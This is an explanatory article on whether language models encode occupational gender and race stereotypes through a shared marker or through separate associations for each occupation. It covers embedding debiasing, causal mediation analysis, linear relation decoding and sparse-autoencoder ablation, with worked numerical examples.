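# Do language models store stereotypes occupation by occupation or through general markers of race and gender?

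## What are the two hypotheses?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn associations between occupations and groups of people from very large collections of text. To test for these associations, a researcher can give the model a list of words that includes "nurse" and "engineer" and instruct it to write "Male" or "Female" after each one. Neither word determines an answer, and the instructions don't give the model the option to decline. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used prompts like this for 41 occupations, along with a version with the labels Black, White, Asian and Hispanic.

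Language models often choose pronouns that match familiar stereotypes about occupations. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave ten models sentences about a person in one of 60 occupations, with the pronoun left blank, and recorded whether "he", "she" or "they" was most likely to fill the blank. For Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the most likely pronoun was "she" for the nurse, the librarian and the secretary, and "he" for the engineer, the plumber and the surgeon.

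Outputs like these do not show how a model gets from "nurse" to "she". Under the **general-marker hypothesis**, the model has one internal signal for each group, such as "female". The word "nurse" activates this signal strongly and "engineer" hardly at all. A later stage of the computation then turns the signal into a label or a pronoun, in the same way for every occupation. The model still has to learn separately how strongly each occupation activates the signal.

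Under the **occupation-specific hypothesis**, the model learns and stores the link from "nurse" to "female" separately from the link from "librarian" to "female", so one can change without the other. A link may cover a few related jobs, such as nurse and dietitian, without extending to the rest.

A simple equation puts the two side by side. Let *s*(*o*) be how far the model leans towards "female" for occupation *o*:

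*s*(*o*) = *w*(*o*) × *m* + *r*(*o*)

Here *m* is the effect of the shared signal on the answer, *w*(*o*) is how strongly the occupation activates that signal, and *r*(*o*) is the occupation's own effect on the answer, separate from the signal. Under the general-marker hypothesis, *r*(*o*) is zero for every job. The occupation-specific hypothesis drops the shared term and leaves only *r*(*o*). Effects in real networks may not add up this neatly, but the equation also allows a mixed case, in which the lean comes partly from a shared signal and partly from occupation-level remainders. Removing the shared signal from such a model would change the lean for every job that activates it but leave each job's remainder, and some remainders might even point the other way.

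Shan and Mueller concluded from an ablation experiment that gender fits the general-marker account and race the occupation-specific one.

Shared leanings can also come from a default pronoun, which is a simpler explanation than a marker. In the pronoun test by Trinley and colleagues, the smallest OLMo-2 model, with one billion parameters, gave "he" as the most likely pronoun for all 60 occupations. The seven-billion-parameter model gave "she" for 55 of them, including engineer and surgeon, and "he" only for carpenter, electrician, mechanic, paramedic and plumber. That looks like a default with a few exceptions. The most likely pronoun is a crude measure, however, because it doesn't distinguish an occupation at 51% "she" from one at 99%.

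### The parts of a model

To choose between the hypotheses, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model between input and output. This is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

A language model splits text into pieces, mostly words and parts of words, and runs them through a stack of **layers**. Each layer does a calculation and passes its results to the next. The numbers a layer computes for a piece of text, usually thousands of them, are its **activations**. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers.

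Researchers often treat an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers, as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A **direction** in that space is a particular weighted mix of the numbers, and a point's position along it gives a single score. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built an "expertise" direction by averaging the activations for sentences in which a user sounds like an expert and subtracting the average for sentences in which the user sounds like a beginner. When they moved the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B further along this direction, the models wrote answers at a higher reading level.

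A gender direction works on the same principle, and one study of it hints at the mixed case. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) derived a gender direction for each of four models from nine word pairs such as "she" and "he", then measured where first names fall along it. Calling a person a nurse moved the name towards the female end. Next they asked each model to guess people's occupations from biographies, swapping in different first names. For each of 28 occupations, they measured how far the model's accuracy depended on the femininity of the name, and how closely the name's position on the gender direction tracked the probability of the right answer. Across occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. A single direction therefore accounted for a good part of the pattern,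 but it did not capture the biased behaviour for some jobs, including nurse. Those exceptions could reflect associations stored for individual occupations, but they could equally come from an imperfect estimate of the direction, and the correlation is consistent with both.

The word **feature** has several meanings in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and the entries of a learned dictionary among them. Here we use the last meaning, in which a feature is one of the components that a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into. Many features have a meaning we can describe. For example, Shan and Mueller looked at a feature in layer 37 of Gemma-2-9B that is active on dates and numerical values.

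A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. One half, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

activation ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *z* measures how active that feature is on the given text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, a trade-off that *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes in detail. The list of features is long because a model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The reconstruction is approximate, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the results "candidate" features. Training does not guarantee that a feature matches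 a human concept such as "female".

**Ablation** means setting a feature, a neuron or a direction to zero, or to some neutral value, and observing what changes in the output. It tests whether that component affects the output or is only correlated with it. For example, a feature might be active every time the word "nurse" appears without influencing the label. Barez and colleagues stress that finding information in a model's activations shows only that it is there, and that an intervention is needed to show that the model's answer depends on it.

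### Scope, overlap and location

A model can connect a person with a gender for good reasons or bad ones. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a collection of test sentences about gender, includes an example of each. "The sister is nice, isn't" continues with "she", and many models continue "The nurse is nice, isn't" the same way. In the first sentence, the model draws on the meaning of "sister". This is **recognition**, which means correctly reading a person's likely group from a word or a name. The second is **stereotyping**, which means assigning a group on the basis of an occupation or trait that does not determine it. It is still stereotyping when most people in the occupation belong to that group. In Bias in Bios, the collection of real biographies from which An and colleagues drew their samples, 90.9% of the nurses are women, but any particular nurse could still be a man.

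A name is weaker evidence of gender than a word like "sister", because many names belong to both men and women, and it is even weaker evidence of race. Shan and Mueller still count inferring demographics from names as recognition, as do Veloso and Schütze, who note that the practice can be inaccurate.

With that distinction in hand, it is possible to separate three questions that studies of bias often run together.

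The two hypotheses disagree about *scope*, which is whether one signal serves all occupations or each occupation has its own. To answer this, a researcher has to compare occupations with one another instead of averaging over them. Fuentes and Mueller warn that averaging can hide biases that exist only in particular occupations.

Recognition and stereotyping *overlap* if they share internal parts of the model. They are then entangled, so removing one damages the other. Veloso and Schütze found severe entanglement for gender in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B.

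*Location* refers to whether the signal sits in a few of the model's components or across many. Trinley and colleagues found a clear contrast in the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model when they zeroed attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Zeroing 11 heads cut accuracy from 94% to 16% on sentences where the model had to retrieve the pronoun already given for an occupation. Zeroing 72 heads cut it only from 80% to 44% on sentences built to test the copying of the most recent pronoun. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that a patient's gender is highly localised in OLMo-7B-Instruct and that race is less so. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) likewise describes information about race and ethnicity as distributed over many features.

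The table sets out four ways in which a model could be built. They are invented for illustration.

| Possible arrangement | Scope | Overlap | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sister", "nurse" and "librarian" all set off one "female" direction in one layer | One signal for all jobs | Shared with recognition | Concentrated |
| All jobs use one stereotype signal that names and words like "sister" never touch, with parts in many layers | One signal for all jobs | Separate from recognition | Spread out |
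| Each job has its own link to a group, all of them side by side in one layer that recognition does not use | One link per job | Separate from recognition | Concentrated |
| Each job has its own link, running through components in many layers that also read names | One link per job | Shared with recognition | Spread out |

Each answer in one column appears alongside both answers in every other column, so a study that finds a concentrated gender signal has not shown that the signal is general. For example, the signal for a patient's gender in a medical note might sit in a single layer and play no part when the model labels nurses and engineers. Entanglement isn't evidence for or against a general marker either, because a hundred separate links for individual occupations could all pass through the parts of the model that process names.

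The distinction between overlap and scope matters for the main experiment. Shan and Mueller describe race bias as "deeply entangled with basic demographic recognition mechanisms", which is a claim about overlap. In the same sentence they attribute it to profession-specific stereotypes, which is a claim about scope. They make the opposite claims about gender bias, attributing it to generalised markers and describing it as more cleanly separated from the model's other abilities. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence.

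### Why the difference matters

If stereotypes run through a general marker, a developer could in principle correct them once. Weakening the marker wherever the model handles occupations would reduce the lean for nurses, engineers and jobs that nobody thought to test. Testing would also take less work, because developers could infer a good deal about other occupations from a sample. But if the model also uses the marker to recognize gender, the correction could impair its handling of words like "sister" and "she".

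Occupation-specific associations would have to be corrected more or less one by one. Model editing, a family of methods that researchers first developed to change single facts in a model, also works on single stereotypes. *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (2024) reports success rates of almost 100% for editing out one biased sentence at a time. Such an edit is harder than a factual one, according to *BiasEdit* (2025), because it has to make the stereotyped sentence less likely and its counterpart more likely at once. The number of edits is a larger difficulty, since Shan and Mueller's 41 occupations and four racial labels alone make 164 pairings, and their list is a small sample of jobs.

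Even if a model stores associations separately, removing one can also change the others. When a model must choose among four labels, any probability removed from one goes to the others, which may strengthen another stereotype. When Shan and Mueller ablated features connected with race, the skew shrank for engineers and sheriffs but grew for janitors and carpenters. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) similarly found that reducing bias along one dimension can have large side effects along others, some good and some bad. A developer who checked only the average, or only the bias being corrected, could miss the jobs and groups for which the correction had increased bias.

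## Where did the idea of a single gender direction come from?

The idea of a single gender direction comes from research on **word embeddings**, which language software used widely before today's chatbots. An embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. Algorithms such as word2vec learn these vectors from text, based on which words appear near each other, so words with related meanings end up with similar vectors. The difference between two words' vectors also reflects how the words are related. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king".

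*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes. The paper used a word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. In this embedding, the difference between "man" and "woman" was also close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". Schmidt had independently found gender bias in embeddings in 2015 and proposed removing a separate gender dimension for each pair of words. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead looked for one direction that would cover all the pairs.

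### From word pairs to one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues started from ten pairs of words, including she/he, woman/man, daughter/son and Mary/John, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences don't all point the same way, because the words in a pair differ in more than gender. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, for example, and each pair has associations of its own. To find what the differences had in common, they used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they took it as the gender direction, *g*.

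A word's **projection** on this direction measures how far it leans towards one gender. When the word's vector *w* and the direction *g* both have length 1, the projection is:

*w* · *g* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*₃₀₀*g*₃₀₀

If *g* points towards the female words, words with positive projections lean female and words with negative ones lean male. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations using a simpler direction, the difference between "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were at the female end, and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher were at the male end. The projections correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. They also correlated at 0.81 with projections from a second embedding, which a different algorithm had learned from web pages, so the pattern was not specific to Google News.

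Most occupation vectors had only a small gender component. Across 327 occupations, the average size of the projection on *g* was 0.08, where 1 would mean that the vector pointed exactly along the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered this substantial, but two random directions in a 300-dimensional space overlap by about 0.05 on average.

The same direction captured gender both in words that are gendered by definition and in words that are only stereotyped. Crowd workers listed words of each kind, such as "waitress" for the first and "sewing" for the second. Checking whether a word was closer to "she" or to "he" gave the expected gender for 92% of the first list and 89% of the second. A general marker used both for recognizing gender and for stereotyping would produce this result.

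To "debias" the embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted each neutral word's component along *g* and rescaled what was left to length 1:

new *w* = (*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*) / ‖*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. As an example, take three invented vectors with three numbers each, and let *g* be (1, 0, 0):

| Word | Original vector | Projection on *g* | Vector after removal |
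|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.6 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| engineer | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −0.6 | (0, 0, −1) |

For "nurse", subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and dividing by the length, 0.8, gives (0, 1, 0). All three words now have a projection of zero.

Bolukbasi and colleagues let words such as "queen" and "sister" keep their gender. They could decide this word by word because an embedding is a table with a separate row for each word. They chose 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. A further step placed every neutral word equally far from both words in a gendered pair, so that "babysit" was no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather".

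The method worked well in the paper's tests. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing, and 6% afterwards. The embedding originally completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", but after debiasing it gave "physician". Its scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

### What the subtraction left behind

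Subtracting *g* in the previous section's equation removes the shared term, *w*(*o*) × *m*, and leaves the occupation's own remainder, *r*(*o*). If the shared direction accounted for the whole stereotype, this remainder would be zero.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that much of the gender bias remained after debiasing. They tested the debiased vectors from Bolukbasi and colleagues and a second set from Zhao and colleagues, who had trained an embedding from scratch to concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector. Gonen and Goldberg set aside inherently gendered words such as "mother" and used the ordinary, biased vectors to determine whether each remaining word had leaned male or female.

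First they took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender leans and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without telling it which way each word leaned. Next they checked whether the number of male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours still correlated with that word's original lean. Finally they trained a classifier on 1,000 words and had it predict the original lean of 4,000 others.

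| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues: before → after | Zhao and colleagues: ordinary → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours, all words | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

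"Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but its neighbours still included "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The invented vectors above show how this can happen. The similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" (the sum of the products of their numbers) is 0.87 before the subtraction and still 0.8 afterwards. The similarity of "nurse" and "engineer" is 0 after the subtraction. In the real embedding the change is usually much smaller. For two occupations that each have the average projection of 0.08, the subtraction lowers their similarity by only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 before rescaling.

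Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a good way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. Their results suggest that stereotypes extend beyond one shared direction, but they don't show that the model stores a separate association for each occupation. If each word's link to a gender were unrelated to the others, a classifier trained on 1,000 words would be right only about half of the time on the other 4,000. Its 89% accuracy means that many words share some structure that remains after the gender direction is removed. That structure could consist of further gender directions or of associations common to groups of related words.

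Some of the remainder may not be about gender. The strongest female-leaning words included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the strongest male-leaning ones included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". An algorithm could separate many of these words by topic, with sport on one side and clothing and the body on the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues had similarly warned that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for other reasons. Whether the words are grouped by topic or by gender matters less for the practical problem that worried Gonen and Goldberg, because a program that screens résumés could learn to favor men from words like these without using an explicit marker of gender.

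### From word vectors to language models

A language model computes a new vector for a word in each sentence, so there is no single table of vectors to correct. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that ELMo, an early model of this kind, has two main gender components, while ordinary embeddings have one. One component seemed to represent gender from the rest of the sentence, and the other the gender associated with the occupation word itself. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) describes a weaker bias along ELMo's gender direction than in ordinary embeddings. Removing the he–she direction from ELMo's first layer, which is a fixed table of word vectors, still made the model's later inferences more neutral, according to *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019).

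These studies analysed vectors and mostly did not show which parts of a model influence its choice of pronoun. To find out, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, put 169 professions into 17 templates to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word in several sizes of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. In their worked example, "he" has a probability of 3.1% after "The nurse said that" and "she" has 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1.

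Causal mediation analysis breaks this change down by component. Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the prompt but gave one or more neurons the values they would have had if the prompt had said "man". If the ratio rose, part of the effect passed through those neurons. Researchers now usually call this kind of copying **activation patching**.

In GPT-2 small, replacing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of replacing all of them. Of these neurons, 57% were in the word vectors at the model's input or in the first layer after them. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) found the strongest neuron effects in the same two places, both in the original GPT-2 small and in versions they had debiased or trained further. Vig and colleagues saw different patterns across layers in models outside the GPT-2 family.

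The test for attention heads was different and used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model had to choose between "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads had the same effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. This test depends on working out which person a pronoun refers to, so the same heads may have little effect in "The nurse said that".

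Finding that gender effects are concentrated in part of the model doesn't establish how many occupations that part affects. The neuron experiment also favours the earliest layers by design, because copying the input values for "man" is close to replacing the word itself. It is therefore better evidence of where GPT-2 carries the gender of "man" than of where it stores the link between nurses and women. The averages could also hide differences between professions. In GPT-2 small, replacing the profession had an average effect of 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones, and different neurons could be important for different professions.

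The individual effects of the neurons in GPT-2 small also added up to only 4.0, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues described this as synergy. But measuring effects as ratios can produce such a gap even if the neurons don't interact. For example, ten neurons that each raised the ratio by 60% would have separate effects adding up to 6 and a joint effect of about 109. Vig and colleagues report, though, that their results held up under other measures.

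### One linear map for many occupations

The idea of a shared direction returned in a different form when Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models retrieve attributes, such as the instrument that a musician plays. They asked whether the same linear map could take a model from any subject to the right attribute:

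output ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the activation for the subject, such as "nurse", at an early or middle layer of the model. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every subject in the relation. To estimate them, Hernandez and colleagues took eight examples, calculated how the model's output responds to small changes in *s*, and averaged the results. They then multiplied *W* by a constant because the estimates were too small.

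Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For the relation between occupation and gender, the map gave the same answer as the full model 98% of the time, which tied for the best result. The figure was 80% for the gender of names and 77% for the gender associated with personal characteristics. It was only 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J could name many of them. They also used the map in reverse to calculate how to change an occupation's activation so that the model would give the other gender, and this worked in every case they tested.

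With only two possible answers, a linear map comes down to a single direction. The model gives "woman" and "man" a score each, and each score is a weighted sum of the output numbers. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the difference between them is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in *s*:

score("woman") − score("man") ≈ *a* · *s* + *c*

The direction *a* and the constant *c* are the same for every occupation. In effect, the map projects each occupation onto one direction and compares the result with a threshold.

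The good fit suggests that GPT-J handles these occupations in much the same way from layer 4 onwards, where Hernandez and colleagues read the activation. This supports one part of the general-marker hypothesis, that a shared later stage turns a signal into an answer. It doesn't show how each occupation got its position along the direction, because the earlier layers could still hold a separate link for every job. It also doesn't show that GPT-J uses the same direction for a word like "sister".

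The sample was also very small. Hernandez and colleagues used eight of the dataset's 19 occupations to estimate the map, which left 11. GPT-J gave the expected gender for 9.6 of these on average, and they tested the map only on those. This excluded the occupations where the model departed from the stereotype, which are the ones most likely to reveal exceptions to a shared rule.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, went further by applying each relation's map to the subjects of other relations. In GPT-J, the maps for the gender of occupations, characteristics and university degrees were largely interchangeable, with around 65% accuracy in any combination. Christ and colleagues concluded that these maps extract a common gender property. The evidence is modest, because there were two possible answers and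 a map that always gave the same one could be right about half the time. Maps for the gender of named people, such as actors and athletes, formed a separate group. If that division reflects how the model works, GPT-J may use one gender signal for many roles and a different one for names.

Newer models still have a gender direction. When An and colleagues repeated the word-pair method in four models, the first component explained 32–42% of the variation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a name's position along that one direction predicted its usual gender about as well as the name's whole vector did (75% accuracy for both). In Mistral-7B, the direction alone was less accurate than the whole vector (68% versus 74%).

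None of the older studies removed a single gender direction from inside a language model and compared the results job by job, so they don't show how much of the stereotype about nurses or engineers depends on that direction.

These studies left even more questions open about race. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the difference between "minorities" and "whites", and found "lawyer" and "legislator" near one end and "butler" and "footballer" near the other. This was a brief example based on one pair of words, and they left measuring and removing racial bias to future work. Vig and colleagues studied only gender. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including some that link names to religions and birthplaces, but none that link occupations to race.

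## How can removing part of a model tell the hypotheses apart?

The two hypotheses predict different results from ablation, the removal of part of a model. Removing a general "female" marker should weaken the stereotypes about nurses, librarians and engineers together, while removing a separate association for nurses should not affect stereotypes about the other jobs. Researchers have to decide which of a model's many features to remove, then work out what it means if the model's answers change or stay the same.

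### Measuring what a feature does

The usual measure is a feature's **indirect effect** on an answer. For a feature *f* and an answer *y*:

indirect effect = log *p*(*y* | *f*) − log *p*(*y* | do(*f* = 0))

The first term is the log-probability of the answer when the model runs normally, and the second is the log-probability after a researcher ablates the feature. The "do" means the researcher intervenes on the feature rather than searching for texts where it happens to be inactive. For Shan and Mueller, *y* is the first token (a word or part of a word) of the model's answer, such as "Female". A positive effect means the feature makes this answer more likely. If a feature raises the probability of "Female" from 50% to 98.2%, its indirect effect is log 0.982 − log 0.5, or about 0.67.

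Measuring exactly how removing a feature changes the log-probability takes a separate run of the model for each feature and prompt. With a dictionary of 16,384 features for each of its 42 layers, Gemma-2-9B has nearly 700,000 features. Most are inactive on any given text, but testing the rest one by one would still be slow, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. A **gradient** is the rate at which the log-probability changes when a feature's activation changes very slightly, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all features.

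The simplest estimate multiplies the feature's activation by its gradient. This works if the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero, but often it doesn't. Suppose the feature in the example has an activation of 4 and the probability of "Female" follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the activation grows. At 4 the curve is nearly flat because the probability is already close to 100%. The gradient there is only 0.018, so the estimate is 4 × 0.018 = 0.07, about a tenth of the true effect.

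**Integrated gradients** avoid this by measuring the gradient at several points between zero and the normal activation:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record how active each feature in a layer is.
2. Scale these activations down towards zero in equal steps.
3. At each step, decode the scaled features back into the model, let it continue, and measure the gradient for each feature.
4. Average each feature's gradients and multiply the result by its original activation.

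For a feature with activation *a* and *N* steps, this gives:

attribution score = *a* × (1/*N*) × Σ (gradient at *f* = (*k*/*N*) × *a*), for *k* = 0, 1, …, *N* − 1

With ten steps, the example gives 0.77, much closer to the true 0.67 than the one-step estimate was.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used ten steps in this way on the features of Pythia-70M, a small open model. They subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed. They found that the one-step estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers. Shan and Mueller adapted their method for Gemma-2. Because all of a layer's features shrink to zero together, each feature's score is its share of a joint effect, which can differ from the effect of removing that feature alone.

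Measuring the probability of a single answer can also mislead. A feature that activates when a label should come next may raise the probabilities of both "Male" and "Female" and lower those of all other words. It would get a high attribution score without favouring either gender.

### Attribution and correlation

A researcher can calculate a **correlation score** without intervening on the model. For the label "Female", the researcher marks each item in the prompts with 1 if the model labelled it "Female" and 0 if not, then computes the Pearson correlation between these marks and the feature's activation. A score near 1 means the feature is active on the items that get the label and inactive on the rest. When Shan and Mueller put the label after the occupation, the marks come from the model's answers, so the score reflects the model's stereotypes rather than the real make-up of the workforce.

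A feature's correlation with "Female" and its attribution score can disagree completely. A feature that is active on "nurse", "librarian" and "receptionist" but inactive on "engineer" and "sheriff" has a high correlation, yet its attribution score is zero if later layers never use it. Conversely, a feature that is about equally active on every item and always pushes the answer towards "Female" has a high attribution score, but its correlation is near zero because its activation hardly varies.

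Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, similarly distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the text a model is given, from output features, which influence the text it produces. They first identified the words each feature's direction would promote if it acted directly on the output. A feature's input score is high if those same words activate it, and its output score is high if amplifying it in a neutral prompt makes them more likely. A feature in layer 8 that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero, and amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

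Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both. Shan and Mueller expected correlation to find features that are sensitive to a group's presence in the input, and attribution to find features that affect the probability of the answer. These two groups correspond only roughly to input and output features, because an early feature that detects "nurse" can have a large indirect effect if later layers use it.

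Neither score measures how many occupations a feature serves. When a researcher averages either score over a list of occupations, a feature that matters a lot only for nurses can rank as high as one that matters a little for every occupation.

### Finding features on one task and removing them on another

Shan and Mueller selected the 100 features in each layer that scored highest on one task, then ablated them while the model did the same task or a different one. In two of the five tasks, the model matched occupations with a race or gender. In two others, it did the same for 400 first names, and in the fifth, it judged how much education each occupation requires.

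The name tasks control for general damage to the model. An ablation that damages the model could appear to remove bias, because a model that picks labels at random gives both nurses and engineers an even split between "Male" and "Female". If the model still labels names correctly after the ablation, general damage is a less likely explanation.

This design works well for measuring overlap between recognition and stereotyping. If removing features found using names changes the answers about occupations, the two tasks share parts of the model. The design tests scope less directly, because that requires comparing results across occupations, and those comparisons are easy to misread.

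### Four occupations

Take four occupations and suppose that a model gives each a score, the log-odds of "Male" against "Female":

log-odds = log (*p*("Male") / *p*("Female"))

A positive score means that "Male" is more likely than "Female", a negative score means the reverse, and zero means they are equally likely. A feature that raises both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the score. The following scores are invented for illustration. Nurse has a score of −3, which is a 5% chance of "Male" if "Male" and "Female" are the only two answers. Cashier has −1 (27%), engineer +2 (88%) and sheriff +3 (95%).

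The table shows what a complete ablation would do in three differently built models. In the mixed model, the shared signal contributes −2 for nurse, −1.5 for cashier, +1 for engineer and +2 for sheriff, and each occupation's own association makes up the rest.

| Occupation | Before | General marker only, marker removed | Separate associations, nurse's removed | Mixture, shared part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
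| Nurse | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cashier | −1 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Engineer | +2 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Sheriff | +3 | 0 | +3 | +1 |

If the model uses a general marker, all four scores go to zero. If it stores separate associations, only the score for nurse changes. In the mixed model, every score changes, but by different amounts, and cashier switches from "Female" to "Male" because its own association is opposite to the shared signal.

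Real ablations are rarely this complete, and researchers often record only the label that the model writes. Shan and Mueller had the model always choose its most likely next token. Suppose now that an ablation removes half of a general marker, or that it pushes every score 1.5 towards "Male":

| Occupation | Before | All scores halved | All scores raised by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −3 (Female) | −1.5 (Female) | −1.5 (Female) |
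| Cashier | −1 (Female) | −0.5 (Female) | +0.5 (**Male**) |
| Engineer | +2 (Male) | +1 (Male) | +3.5 (Male) |
| Sheriff | +3 (Male) | +1.5 (Male) | +4.5 (Male) |

Halving the scores makes the model less certain. The chance of "Male" falls from 95% to 82% for sheriff and rises from 5% to 18% for nurse. But no label changes, so counting labels can't distinguish this ablation from one that missed the gender signal entirely. Unchanged labels therefore don't prove that the ablated features form a general marker.

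In the last column, the ablation affects all four occupations equally, but only the label for cashier changes, because cashier was the closest to a tie. Counting label changes would wrongly suggest that the ablated features were specific to cashiers, so uneven changes in the answers don't prove that the mechanisms are separate.

A general marker can still produce uneven changes in the log-odds. Removing it completely changes the log-odds by 3 for nurse and 1 for cashier, because nurse activates it more strongly. The changes should be *proportional* to the original scores if the model uses only a general marker, but they need not be if it stores separate associations.

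### How the size of the dictionary affects the result

The features also depend on the researcher's choices, especially the number of features in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A larger dictionary often has several narrower features in place of one broad feature, which is called **feature splitting**. For instance, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate features for tokens starting with a capital "L" and a small "l", where a smaller dictionary might have one for both.

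They also described a less obvious problem, **feature absorption**, in which a general feature appears intact but fails to activate on particular words. Suppose a model represents "nurse" as the sum of a "female" direction and a "nurse" direction. An SAE could rebuild this activation with two features:

activation = 1 × *d*(female) + 1 × *d*(nurse)

But it could also learn a single feature whose direction is already the sum:

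activation = 1 × *d*(female + nurse)

Both reconstructions are perfect, but training penalises active features, so it favours the second, which uses one instead of two. The "female" feature then does not activate on "nurse", although the model still uses the same "female" direction. This can happen when the specific concept nearly always comes with the general one, so it would probably affect the occupations with the strongest stereotypes most.

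Chanin and colleagues studied a simpler concept, the first letter of a word. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" did not activate on the word "short", while a feature specific to "short" did. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so the word-specific feature had also encoded the general information that the word starts with S.

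In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same four-layer language model, which had been trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. Ablating the general feature in the larger dictionary would leave the "Lily" feature intact, so a researcher might conclude that the model handles this name separately.

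Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs that were larger or allowed fewer active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives average rates of up to about 0.35 but notes that they depend on thresholds set by hand. Chanin and colleagues think their measure is more likely to underestimate absorption than to overestimate it.

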